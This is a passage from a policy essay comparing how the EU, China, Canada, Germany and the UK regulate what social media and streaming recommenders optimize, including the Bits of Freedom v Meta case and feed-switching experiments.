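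In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, Griffin objects that the risk categories are so broad and ambiguous that they could cover a huge range of policy issues. Article 34 does not mention disinformation, yet companies, officials, researchers and campaigners strongly agree that it is one of the most important issues. By settling on it, they made a political choice about which harms deserve attention first. Calling the result a "risk assessment" makes that choice look like a technical exercise.

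"Civic discourse" shows what is at stake. One reader may think it healthy when citizens are calm and well informed, and another when they argue fiercely and turn out to vote. The outrage clip is a risk by the first standard and possibly an asset by the second. Someone has to choose, and several bodies have tried:

- **The companies** choose first, in their own assessments. TikTok's account of harm to adults shows how much the framing matters. It attributes the risk partly to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which makes users' habits part of the problem alongside the feed.
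- **Civil society groups** have proposed a standard. Liberties, a network of civil-rights organizations, reads Article 34 as protecting the electorate's interest in living in a stable and well-functioning democracy. It then asks what kind of public debate such a democracy needs and treats departures from that as risks. In Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, reviewers score companies' reports on, among other things, how broadly they understand civic discourse and whether they blame misuse or the structure of the service.
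- **The Commission** has supplied part of a standard itself. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), on elections, recommend reducing the prominence of election disinformation, including deceptive material that fact-checkers have found to be false.

The election guidelines are the evidence hardest to reconcile with Husovec's position. They recommend making false material about elections less prominent, though much of it is lawful. Companies may choose other measures, but the Commission, which issued the guidelines, can also fine them. Critics call this censorship. A company that wants to avoid a dispute will probably follow the recommendation, much as Chinese platforms favour official accounts to be safe.

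"Well-being" looks more scientific, because researchers can measure sleep, mood and hours of use. They can show that a feed makes teenagers sleep half an hour less, but not whether the fun they had or the friends they talked to were worth the lost sleep. Someone still has to judge where to set the threshold. The Commission has so far enforced the duty mostly where that judgment is popular. In a 2025 survey that the Board cites, 93 percent of Europeans favoured action to protect minors from the negative impact of social media on their mental health.

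The DSA is therefore close to neutral between political parties and opinions, but it treats free expression, open elections, children's rights and mental health as values worth protecting. Companies and the Commission decide how much of each to give up for the others. The DSA's instruction is much weaker than China's duty to promote, and companies must justify their choices in published reports. The EU has begun to make these values more specific in its rules for children.

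### The guidelines on minors

The DSA's separate duty to protect children, Article 28, covers every online platform open to minors except those run by the smallest companies. It requires a high level of privacy, safety and security. On 14 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to achieve this. They recommend making accounts private by default, switching off features that encourage excessive use, and changing recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content.

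The guidelines come closest to setting an objective in their recommendations on which signals a recommender should learn from. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls them the first regulatory framework to separate implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit input, such as chosen topics, feedback and survey answers. Under the guidelines, platforms should prioritize explicit input, which Better Internet for Kids' *Recommender systems and search features*, an EU summary for the public, describes as "active user choices and feedback". The guidelines also recommend that this feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed, so that a teenager who asks to see less of something does not get it back the next day.

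This would be a large change for TikTok. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), computer scientists at Northeastern University, describe how its feed starts by drawing inferences from signals such as how long a new user watches each video. Other social networks start by asking people whom they want to follow. TikTok's users therefore have less explicit control over what they see.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Board reports that the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it enforces Article 28. A platform that ignores them would need to explain convincingly how else it protects minors. They also don't specify how far explicit feedback should outweigh everything else, which is the number that matters most. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that it planned to evaluate the guidelines in 2026.

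### Two proposals for binding rules

In October 2025 a committee of the European Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported. The Commission went some way towards this on 17 September 2026, when it proposed the EU KIDS Act. Most press coverage dealt with its minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account without a parent. For recommenders, the important provision is Article 10, which Rijo (2026) describes in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. For users under 18, a platform would have to:

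1. give priority and "primary weight" to preferences that users have stated explicitly;
2. switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour;
3. stop relying on personal data from outside the service;
4. avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, including through repetition.

The platform would also have to evaluate its recommender with measures of quality, safety and mental health. This rule on signals would come much closer to setting a recommender's objective than anything in the DSA does. Teenagers' feeds would have to show them what they say they want, within limits that protect them from some of what they might ask for. Whether those limits are paternalistic is a separate question.

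An engineer would still be unsure how to apply these rules. Suppose an app adds a predicted answer to "was this worth your time?" to the scores of the four clips, with a weight of 1. The cooking lesson rises to first place with a score of 1.30, of which 0.80 comes from the predicted answer. The outrage clip scores 1.20, of which only 0.30 comes from the answer. Explicit feedback makes up most of the first score but only a quarter of the second, so it is unclear whether it has "primary weight". The app would also have to predict most of the answers from viewing behaviour, which may be the kind of signal that the second rule switches off.

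Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* why the Commission concentrated on design. Member states have traditionally judged media content for children by their own cultural standards. Autoplay, notifications and recommenders work in much the same way whatever content they carry, so the EU can regulate them as part of its single market. That makes the proposal easier to defend as culturally neutral, but "quality" will still need a definition, and German and Maltese regulators may define it differently.

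The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is a consumer-protection law and covers adults too. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations, including a general ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 25 of the DSA contains a similar ban, but only for online platforms, whereas the new one would bind every trader with an online interface. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Two days before the proposal was published, Isola expected it to give consumers effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

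Dittmer argues that only binding design rules will change how social media works, and that regulators should stop "tinkering around the edges". Experience with the risk duty gives this argument some support, since TikTok could describe the danger accurately in its own report and still choose how much repetition to allow. But companies can get around specific rules by replacing a prohibited feature with a new one that has the same effect. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope, coherence and capacity to protect people effectively.

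Neither proposal is law. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on each text, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only twelve months after it entered into force. Until then, the Commission has to rely on the DSA's general duties if it wants TikTok to change its feed.

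## Letting users switch off personalization

The DSA also lets users of the largest platforms refuse the personalized feed, a remedy that does not depend on the Commission's view of what harms people. China has had a similar rule since March 2022. Both rules give users some say in a recommender's objective. If people can easily leave a feed they dislike, officials have less need to decide what a good one contains.

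### What the two laws require

In DigiChina's translation, Article 17 of China's Provisions requires companies either to let users opt out of having their individual characteristics targeted or to provide "a convenient option to switch off algorithmic recommendation services". In the Chinese text, "convenient" (便捷) describes only the off switch, so a company that offers the opt-out instead could argue that the opt-out need not be easy to find. Companies must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe them.

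Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Where several options exist, platforms must make the control for choosing between them "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the screen where the ranking appears. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommenders. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely.

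| | China's Provisions | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| In force | March 2022 | 2023 for very large platforms, 2024 for others |
| Explaining the ranking | Basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms (Article 16) | Main parameters (Article 27) |
| Leaving personalization | Every recommendation service (Article 17) | Very large platforms and search engines (Article 38) |
| Adjusting personalization | Choosing or deleting tags (Article 17) | Whatever options the platform offers (Article 27) |
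| Choosing another provider's ranking | No duty | No duty |

The Chinese rule came first and covers more services. It requires even a small shopping app in China to let users switch off personalization, which the EU rule does not require of a platform with 40 million users in the EU.

Companies and officials tend to call all the powers in the last three rows "control", although some affect the predictions in the ranking score and others affect the weights. A user who deletes the tag "celebrities" or taps "not interested" changes the predictions, but the company still decides how much a share counts. A user who turns off personalization stops the platform from using personal data to make the predictions. Whether the same weights still apply depends on what the platform offers instead. Users can choose whose weights apply only if they can choose another provider's ranking.

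### What replaces the personalized feed

A ban on profiling excludes one kind of input but leaves open what the system should maximize without it, and the possible replacements differ a good deal. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), by the Brussels-based network European Digital Rights (EDRi), suggests that YouTube could show a curated list of popular videos, or those that other people have watched most in the past hour, day or week. It also points to LinkedIn, which lets users put the most recent posts first, and to the open-source video platform PeerTube, which can sort by date, popularity or likes. Any of these objectives would comply with the DSA.

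A platform could even keep the same objective. Suppose the app with the four clips stops using personal data but keeps its formula, with a weight of 1 for finishing a clip and 2 for sharing it. It now predicts how an average user would behave. If that user has a 50 percent chance of finishing the outrage clip and a 25 percent chance of sharing it, the clip scores 1.00. If the gossip scores 0.75, the firefighters 0.50 and the cooking lesson 0.40, the app now ranks the outrage clip first for everybody. It still maximizes engagement, although it no longer profiles anyone.

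In China, the feed that replaces the personalized one must also promote mainstream values. Articles 6 and 11 make no exception for users who have switched personalization off. These users may well see more approved material than before, because items chosen to match their tastes no longer take up places in the feed.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The Amsterdam District Court issued the first court ruling on these parts of the DSA. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organizations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator (Golunova 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the court for an urgent order ahead of the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October.

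Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but according to Bits of Freedom (2025), Meta hid them behind a logo, and people who chose them lost direct access to features such as direct messages. The apps also went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved between sections, for example from the home page to the short videos in Reels. Bits of Freedom argued that Meta wanted people in the profiled feed because it could show them more advertisements based on their interests and behaviour.

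The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. The harder legal question was whether the apps had to remember a user's choice, because Article 27(3) does not explicitly require it. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that users select a feed without profiling deliberately, and that tapping from the home page to Reels is not a decision to undo that choice. The court also reasoned that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It therefore found a breach of Article 25, on deceptive design, as well as of Article 27. It connected this autonomy with the freedom to gather information, on which democratic elections depend.

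The court ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice across sections and after a restart, and to make the option directly accessible on Instagram's Android home page, in Reels, and on Facebook's home page. It pointed to the comments sections of both platforms as a model, where users could tap "For you" or "Latest". If Meta did not comply within two weeks, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

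Meta had argued that any order should expire after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri observes in *Ineffective by design* that together these arguments amounted to a refusal to comply, since the order would have lapsed long before Meta finished the work. Meta also cited its measures against election risks, but the court held that these did not replace its duties under the DSA, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

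On 28 October, the day before the election that had made the case urgent, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta had not changed anything by the time of the vote. It had told the judges that the changes affected the core of both systems and needed testing, as well as approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom wanted a quick temporary fix, but the judges thought it would save little time and carry much greater risks.

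Meta introduced the new controls on 6 January 2026, but about 4 percent of users had to wait until mid-March while the company dealt with bugs. Most Dutch users can now choose a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow, and their choice is saved (Bits of Freedom, 2026). One working day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its substantive objections but continued to dispute the urgency of the case and the original deadline.

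On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta would now reach the maximum after 100 days of non-compliance, up from 50. The new maximum is still small for a company of Meta's size, and the judges rejected the €100 million that Bits of Freedom had requested.

The judgment also leaves platforms considerable room to make the alternative unattractive. Bits of Freedom complained that Instagram's iPhone app marks the other feed only with a small "v" beside "For You". The judges considered this clear enough because people commonly recognise the symbol as a dropdown arrow. They did not rule on the features that disappear when a user leaves the profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint. The orders make the alternative easier to find and keep, but do not require Meta to make it as useful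 as the default.

Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Meta has also announced separate proceedings on the substance of the case. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands. Meta maintains that the Commission and European regulators should settle the matter, not national courts. Fabbri finds that argument legally unsound but asks why the Commission had still not explained in any detail what Article 27(3) requires.

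### Empty pages on YouTube and Zhihu

On 10 March 2026, the day of the Dutch appeal judgment, EDRi (2026) announced a complaint about YouTube to the Belgian regulator. The complaint describes tests of YouTube's website and Android app in February. Users could stop profiled recommendations only by switching off YouTube History, the record of what they had watched, which many people use to find videos again. Switching it off took at least five steps on the website and seven in the app. None of the screens mentioned that a recommender without profiling existed.

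With History off, YouTube's home page was blank except for a permanent prompt to turn it back on, which took two clicks. YouTube still recommended videos alongside the one the user was watching, presumably without profiling, so the company evidently has the technology to do this. EDRi argues that the blank page breaks Article 38, which requires an alternative without profiling for each recommender, including the one on the home page.

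An empty home page might suit people who come for one video and don't want to keep watching, but it leaves those who object to profiling but still want to browse with no videos to choose from. EDRi asks for a lasting choice on the home page that does not depend on viewing history. These findings come from a complainant, and Google may contest them, but they fit a wider pattern. Fabbri's dissertation also examines the audit and risk reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and concludes that all three platforms do little more than the minimum.

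Xiong Jie, a Chinese IT professional, had a similar experience four years earlier. The day after Article 17 took effect, Xiong published an article that CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong tried the new switches on the shopping app Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and found that several major apps had hidden them well. With personalization off, Zhihu's "Select" page offered no more than three new items a day, kept repeating old answers, and sometimes showed the same item twice on the first page.

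Xiong suspected Zhihu of a deliberate "slowdown" meant to drive users back to personalization. The evidence was one person's test in the first days of the rule, and Zhihu might not have had a replacement ready. But Zhihu already had a hot list, the most visited part of the site, and never used it to fill the page. Xiong proposed reversing the default, so that companies would need a user's express permission before personalizing anything.

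### What happens when personalization stops

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment by the Chinese shopping group Alibaba that measured what its users would lose without personalization. The experiment included 555,800 randomly selected customers. The home-page recommender used its usual data on demographics, browsing, clicks and purchases for one group, and no personal data for the other.

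*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from USC Marshall, the lead researcher's business school, reports that customers without personalization were 75 percent less likely to click on a recommended product and that the value of their purchases was 81 percent lower. Their recommendations were also concentrated on fewer products. Small sellers of unusual goods suffered, while large, well-known merchants were hardly affected. Browsing and purchases fell most among new customers, women and people in smaller cities and towns.

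Three of the five researchers worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in showing that privacy rules are expensive. Still, the experiment was large and randomized, and a purchase is better evidence than a click that someone valued a recommendation. The main difficulty in applying the results to Article 17 is that these customers didn't choose to switch personalization off, and people who do may miss it less. Alibaba also tested only one replacement, its own recommender without the data, and a better one might have lost fewer sales.

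On social media, the usual replacement for a personalized feed is a chronological one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this change during the 2020 US election in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports a sample of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented. From October to December, some saw the newest posts first while the others kept the normal feed. Meta took part in the research but could not censor the findings.

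People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. The chronological feed was therefore better by some standards and worse by others, as one would expect, since nobody designed it to be good for its readers. After three months, their political knowledge and polarization did not differ significantly from the other group's.

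In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off. Their study casts doubt on the conclusion many people drew from this null result, that feed algorithms have little effect on politics. In the summer of 2023, they paid active X users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. They assigned the feeds at random, so some participants kept the one they already used and others had to change.

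Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised users' engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Among those who switched, 41 percent had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one produced no comparable change in the other direction. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility between the parties' supporters.

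Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference partly to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organizations. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Even with the algorithm off, participants who had spent the seven weeks with it would see 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts.

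The study has weaknesses. Most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and people who had already chosen the chronological feed may react differently from others in ways the researchers could not measure. X has also rewritten its recommender since 2023. But the mechanism is plausible on any platform where a feed suggests whom to follow, so a user who switches personalization off may still see much of the content it introduced.

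### Does the option justify the default?

A platform can defend its own objective by pointing to users' right to switch off personalization. It can argue that anyone who dislikes the feed may turn it off, so those who stay have accepted it. The Alibaba results give this argument some support, because they suggest that personalization often finds things people want. In 2023, X's users could also switch easily to a chronological tab, yet 76 percent of the participants were using the algorithmic feed when the experiment began.

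The algorithmic feed was also X's default, however, so the figure doesn't show how many people preferred it and how many had never thought about it. The 24 percent who had switched were older on average, more likely to have a college education and more interested in hard news, so they were not typical users. Opinion of algorithmic recommendation looks much less favourable when gathered in other ways. In *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, Ruohonen (2023) analysed responses to the EU's 2020 public consultation on the DSA. Many respondents did not want algorithms to recommend anything to them, and 583 said they lacked sufficient information about why they saw a recommendation, while 58 said they had at least some. People who answer official consultations are unusual too, but their answers were not set by a default.

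Little is known about how many people in China and the EU use these options. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research that would include how often users switch to a recommender without profiling. Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret for some platforms. If very few people had completed YouTube's seven steps, that would be weak evidence that everyone else liked profiling, because YouTube never told them in the app that there was an alternative.

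For the defence to work, users have to know about the option, be able to keep it, and get something worth having in return. Meta's old design didn't let users keep the option, and by EDRi's account YouTube neither makes users aware of it nor gives them a worthwhile alternative. These conditions are now closest to being met for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta could publish the share of them who keep the profiled feed even though they can leave it permanently with a few taps. If most do, Meta will have a better argument than it had in 2025.

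But the experiment on X raises a problem that better opt-out controls cannot solve. By the time people decide whether to leave the default feed, it may have influenced their opinions and which accounts they follow, so their decision may not be independent of it. Users also cannot consent on behalf of others. The right to switch off a personalized feed does not help a person mocked in an outrage video, because the video still circulates in other people's feeds.

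### Ranking by someone else

Many people who dislike a platform's objective would probably prefer a personalized feed with a different goal, such as fewer quarrels or more local news, to one that shows the newest post first. Third-party ranking would give them that option. The platform would still store the posts, but a newspaper, a charity or a software company would rank them. In the example of the four clips, one provider could rank by shares and another by the predicted answer to "was this worth your time?", which would put the cooking lesson first.

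Researchers can re-rank a platform's feed without the platform's help. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down in X's feed. This changed how participants felt about their political opponents, which neither switch in Gauthier and colleagues' own study did. Re-ranking a feed can therefore have more effect than leaving it.

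Turning such an extension into a service for millions of people would be much harder. Most people use social media through phone apps, which browser extensions generally cannot rearrange. An outside provider can reorder only the posts that the platform has already selected and sent. It would need the user's history to make good predictions, which creates a new privacy risk, and it would have to earn money, perhaps from advertisements that again reward engagement. A platform has little reason to help a competitor, and neither Article 17 nor the DSA's rules on recommenders require it to.

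## Democratic laws that require some content to be promoted

Some democracies, like authoritarian states, require services to promote certain content. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom all have laws that make some services give chosen programmes or broadcasters a prominent place. The three laws grew out of broadcasting law, which has long reserved airtime for domestic programmes and good channel positions for public broadcasters. They deal mainly with television and music services, and much less with social media.

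### Canada: an outcome without a formula

Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 extended the *Broadcasting Act* (1991) to internet services such as Netflix. These services must "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. They must also ensure that "any means of control of the programming generates results allowing its discovery", wording broad enough to include a recommender.

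The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the broadcasting regulator, can impose conditions on how a service presents its programmes. But section 9.1(8) forbids it to require "a specific computer algorithm or source code" for this purpose. In the example of the four clips, the CRTC could not order the app to add 0.5 to the firefighter clip's score. It could probably order the app to give Canadian clips a fifth of its prominent positions, leaving the engineers to find a bonus that achieved this. If the company later changed its other weights, that target would still require the same result, whereas a fixed bonus could have a different effect.

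The regulator has not set such a target. In its policy of 21 May 2026, the CRTC (2026) defined content as discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, even when they are not looking for it. Under the policy, services should present Canadian and Indigenous material consistently in landing pages, recommendations, carousels and playlists, not only in a special Canadian row. The CRTC considered uniform targets premature because the industry has no accepted way to measure visibility and many services do not use the legal definition of a Canadian programme. Each service will instead make its own measurable commitments, starting with a baseline. The first general review will follow three years of reporting.

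Commissioner Bram Abramson dissented. Abramson pointed out that people can identify a forgotten song by humming it, yet the companies that build such tools have no data feed that shows which songs are Canadian. Abramson wanted work on shared data to start at once, because otherwise the regulator might have to judge companies by measures the companies designed themselves.

Still, a Canadian label is easier to define than a "positive energy" label. Under the Act, the CRTC must consider whether Canadians hold the rights to a programme and fill the key creative positions, both of which can be proved with contracts and passports. It must also consider whether the programme furthers Canadian artistic and cultural expression, which requires more judgment.

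The Act generally does not apply to what users upload to social media. The CRTC may extend it to some uploads that earn money, but must respect freedom of expression in doing so. The Canadian rule therefore does not cover most of TikTok's feed, while the Chinese rule covers Douyin's.

The policy has also become part of a trade dispute with the United States. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* that the policy played a role in ending trade talks in August. The CRTC decided to continue implementing the rules but had not set dates for its proceedings. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple later raised the discoverability rules with American negotiators.

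### Germany: menus, feeds and public broadcasters

Germany's states regulate the media jointly through the Interstate Media Treaty (*MStV*), which took effect in November 2020. Its prominence rule, § 84, requires user interfaces, such as the menu from which people choose a channel or an app on a smart TV, to keep certain services easy to find. LFK's *Grundsätze zur leichten Auffindbarkeit von Public-Value-Angeboten* (2025) explains that the treaty names some of these services, including the public broadcasters', and that the state media authorities choose others. The authorities consider, among other things, how much political and regional news a private service carries, its share of European works and what it offers young people.

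On 29 May 2026 the authorities released the current list of private services, Die Medienanstalten's *Gesamtliste der privaten Angebote gem. § 84 Abs. 5 Satz 1 MStV* (2026), and gave interface providers six months to implement it. The list includes a regional television news programme, "17:30 SAT.1 Bayern", and the Berlin hit-music station 104.6 RTL.

"Easy to find" is vague. After the first selection, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Public Value Content Selected* that it was unclear whether interfaces had to favour the listed services over others. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the treaty does not require a recommended order of services, but the authorities and the public broadcasters then drew one up. Die Medienanstalten also use this order as a benchmark when checking compliance, so a cautious manufacturer will probably copy it.

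Users must be able to rearrange the menu easily and permanently, unless the provider can show that this is technically impossible or disproportionately difficult. In effect, the state influences a default that viewers can undo, whereas a Chinese user who switches off personalization still gets the approved material.

Search engines and social networks fall under a separate rule for "media intermediaries", which does not require them to promote anything. They must explain the main criteria by which they select and rank material, and they may not discriminate against journalistic services. A platform breaks the rule if, for example, it systematically departs from its published criteria to a newspaper's disadvantage without good reason. It may rank widely shared articles higher, but it may not secretly lower one newspaper's ranking. A drafting error delayed the statute containing the detailed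 procedures, which took effect only on 1 January 2025 (Etteldorf, 2025, *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into force*). The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the planned reform of the treaty keeps both the prominence rule and the ban on discrimination.

The treaty does set an objective for the recommenders that public broadcasters such as ARD and ZDF run in their own streaming libraries. These recommenders must support the open formation of opinion and a broad public debate. Such an instruction is easier to justify for a public body that households fund through a compulsory fee than for a private company. But an engineer would still have to decide whether "broad" means a range of subjects or a range of political opinions.

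### The United Kingdom: prominence for apps

British law already secured good positions for public service channels in the television programme guide, and the Media Act 2024 extends this to internet television. Menus on connected televisions and streaming devices must give "appropriate" prominence to the apps of public service broadcasters, such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX. Ministers decide which menus the duty covers. The regulator, Ofcom, designates the apps, issues a code of practice and enforces the duty.

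Ofcom and the manufacturers have to work out much of what "appropriate" means, particularly where a home screen arranges its rows differently for each viewer. The duty does not cover social media feeds on phones, so a viewer who finds iPlayer immediately on the television may never see a BBC report on TikTok.

### Do people watch what the law promotes?

There is very little evidence about the effects of these laws. The CRTC is only now asking services for baseline figures, so nobody can yet say what its policy has changed. The German lists record which services must be easy to find, but not whether more people use them.

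The CRTC suggests counting both how often a service shows Canadian items and how often people click on them. The first number can rise without the second. Suppose a home page shows 100 Canadian items per 1,000 and viewers click on 4 percent of them, for 4 clicks. If the service doubles the number to 200 by adding programmes that interest viewers less, and the click rate falls to 2 percent, there are still 4 clicks, and viewing probably has not changed. Toutiao's internal tests, in which worthier material drove readers away, suggest that this could happen.

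### The three laws and Article 11

| | China, Article 11 | Canada | Germany, § 84 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law promotes | Information that fits mainstream values | Canadian programmes and services, including French and Indigenous ones | Public broadcasters and selected private services | Public service broadcasters' apps |
| Who decides what qualifies | Companies, subject to the authorities' interpretation | CRTC | The treaty and the state media authorities | Ofcom, within the Act's criteria |
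| Where it applies | First screens, hot searches, ranked lists, pop-ups | Landing pages, recommendations, carousels, search | Menus of televisions and similar devices | Menus of designated television devices |
| Effect on personalized ranking | Yes | Yes, but the regulator cannot prescribe an algorithm | Little, as feeds need only avoid discrimination | Possible on personalized home screens |
| How to challenge a decision | Administrative review, or courts under Party leadership | Federal Court of Appeal, on questions of law or jurisdiction | Administrative courts | Judicial review |

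The Canadian and German laws differ in kind from China's rules because they do not select content for promotion by its political position. A film that ridicules the prime minister counts as Canadian if it meets the same tests as any other film, and the Act's aims include exposing the public to "differing views on matters of public concern". The German criteria favour political news without favouring any political position. By contrast, one of the seven kinds of content that China's 2019 rules encourage is explanation of Xi Jinping Thought.

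Courts can also check these laws. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal paused payments of about $1.25 million a year per company that the CRTC had ordered from streaming services, according to a Canadian Press story carried by Lethbridge News Now in June 2026. The payments were to fund content, not to make it more prominent, but the CRTC ordered them under the same Act that covers prominence. By contrast, the five Chinese platforms that officials punished over their trending lists in September 2025 accepted the criticism at once.

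The CRTC's independence from the government is less clear. The Canadian cabinet may give it only general directions on broad policy, and must first publish them and allow at least 30 days for comments. In June 2026, the cabinet told the CRTC to review a decision that had tripled streaming services' required contributions from 5 percent of their Canadian revenues (Van Dyk, 2026, *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*). An application to the CRTC called this "political interference" (Legree, 2026, *Liberals accused of violating CRTC independence in regulatory challenge*). An official told The Canadian Press that a planned new direction would not affect discoverability, rdnewsnow reported.

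A Canadian government can pressure its regulator, but opponents can see it happening and object. The CAC has no comparable independence, because its head is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

Other differences from China's rules are of degree. One aim of Canadian broadcasting law is to strengthen "national identity and cultural sovereignty", which is also a state's view of what is good for its citizens. Companies have to guess what a regulator will accept as "easy to find" or "appropriate", though these terms are less vague than "positive energy". A Canadian streaming service that added a bonus for domestic drama would be making the same calculation as a Chinese app that adds one for Party media. A later government that filled the CRTC with loyalists could use this existing technique to promote content it favored.

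### Established broadcasters and national taste

Critics object that prominence rules help organizations that are already well known. The British duty covers the apps of existing public service broadcasters. German broadcasters must apply for the list within a fixed period, so one that launches too late has to wait for the next round, while an established hit-music station gets prominence.

The other complaint is that officials impose a national taste on people who want something else. Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online*, criticizes a stricter provincial law, Quebec's Bill 109. Quebec's legislature adopted it in December 2025 with support from every party, but it was not yet in force in August 2026. The law lets the government regulate the proportion of original French-language content on a streaming service and how the service promotes that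 content. Geist says this is in effect a quota and expects services to meet it by cutting their English-language programmes.

A hypothetical example shows why that is plausible. Suppose a service has 9,000 English titles and 1,000 French ones, and faces a 20 percent quota for French titles. It can add 1,250 French titles or drop 5,000 English ones. Dropping titles may be cheaper, at least until subscribers notice, but it gives French speakers nothing new to watch. Quebec has not yet set a percentage, so the size of the problem is unknown. A rule that only requires prominence does less damage because every title stays in the catalogue.

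Supporters reply that the market alone produces too little local and public-interest work. A drama in French may cost as much to make as one in English, but it has far fewer potential viewers in North America. Local news also benefits people who never watch it, because a mayor who expects scrutiny may behave better. The CRTC writes that certain channels, including those serving Indigenous people and linguistic minorities, offer programming that may be "difficult to monetize" but is essential to diversity. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, German media authorities call the variety of local and national providers "the best media-related protective shield for German democracy".

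These are good reasons to pay for such work but weaker reasons to change a ranking, because a programme must be made before a ranking can promote it. The CRTC plans to require ownership groups with Canadian revenues of at least $100 million, other than the public broadcaster, to put 1.55 percent of their annual audiovisual revenues into a fund for these channels.

Prominence is a better remedy when people might like an existing programme but the company that controls the menu would rather they watched something else. Independent channels told the CRTC that cable and satellite companies favour their own services. The CRTC now expects Canadian services to get visibility "no less favourable" than comparable foreign ones, and to be treated fairly alongside the platform's own. Equal treatment is easier to defend than a quota because nobody has to decide that Canadian programmes are better for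 the viewer.

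## Legitimacy: who may set the objective

Elected parliaments approved the prominence rules in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, while the CAC and three other government bodies issued China's Provisions. Whether that difference matters depends on what gives a rule-maker legitimacy, meaning the right, as distinct from the power, to make binding decisions for others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two meanings of "legitimacy". In the descriptive sense used by the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule, whether because of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if it really has that right. People can be wrong about who deserves their obedience, so a government can be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

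In the normative sense, a rule can be legal without being legitimate. The Provisions are valid Chinese law, but that doesn't establish that the people who made them had the right to do so. Popularity doesn't make a rule legitimate either, because a majority might vote to push posts in a minority language to the bottom of every feed. Good results are also not enough. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines an AI system that governs all public communication, serves everyone's interests and shares the benefits fairly. Lazar argues that people could still ask what gave it the right to rule.

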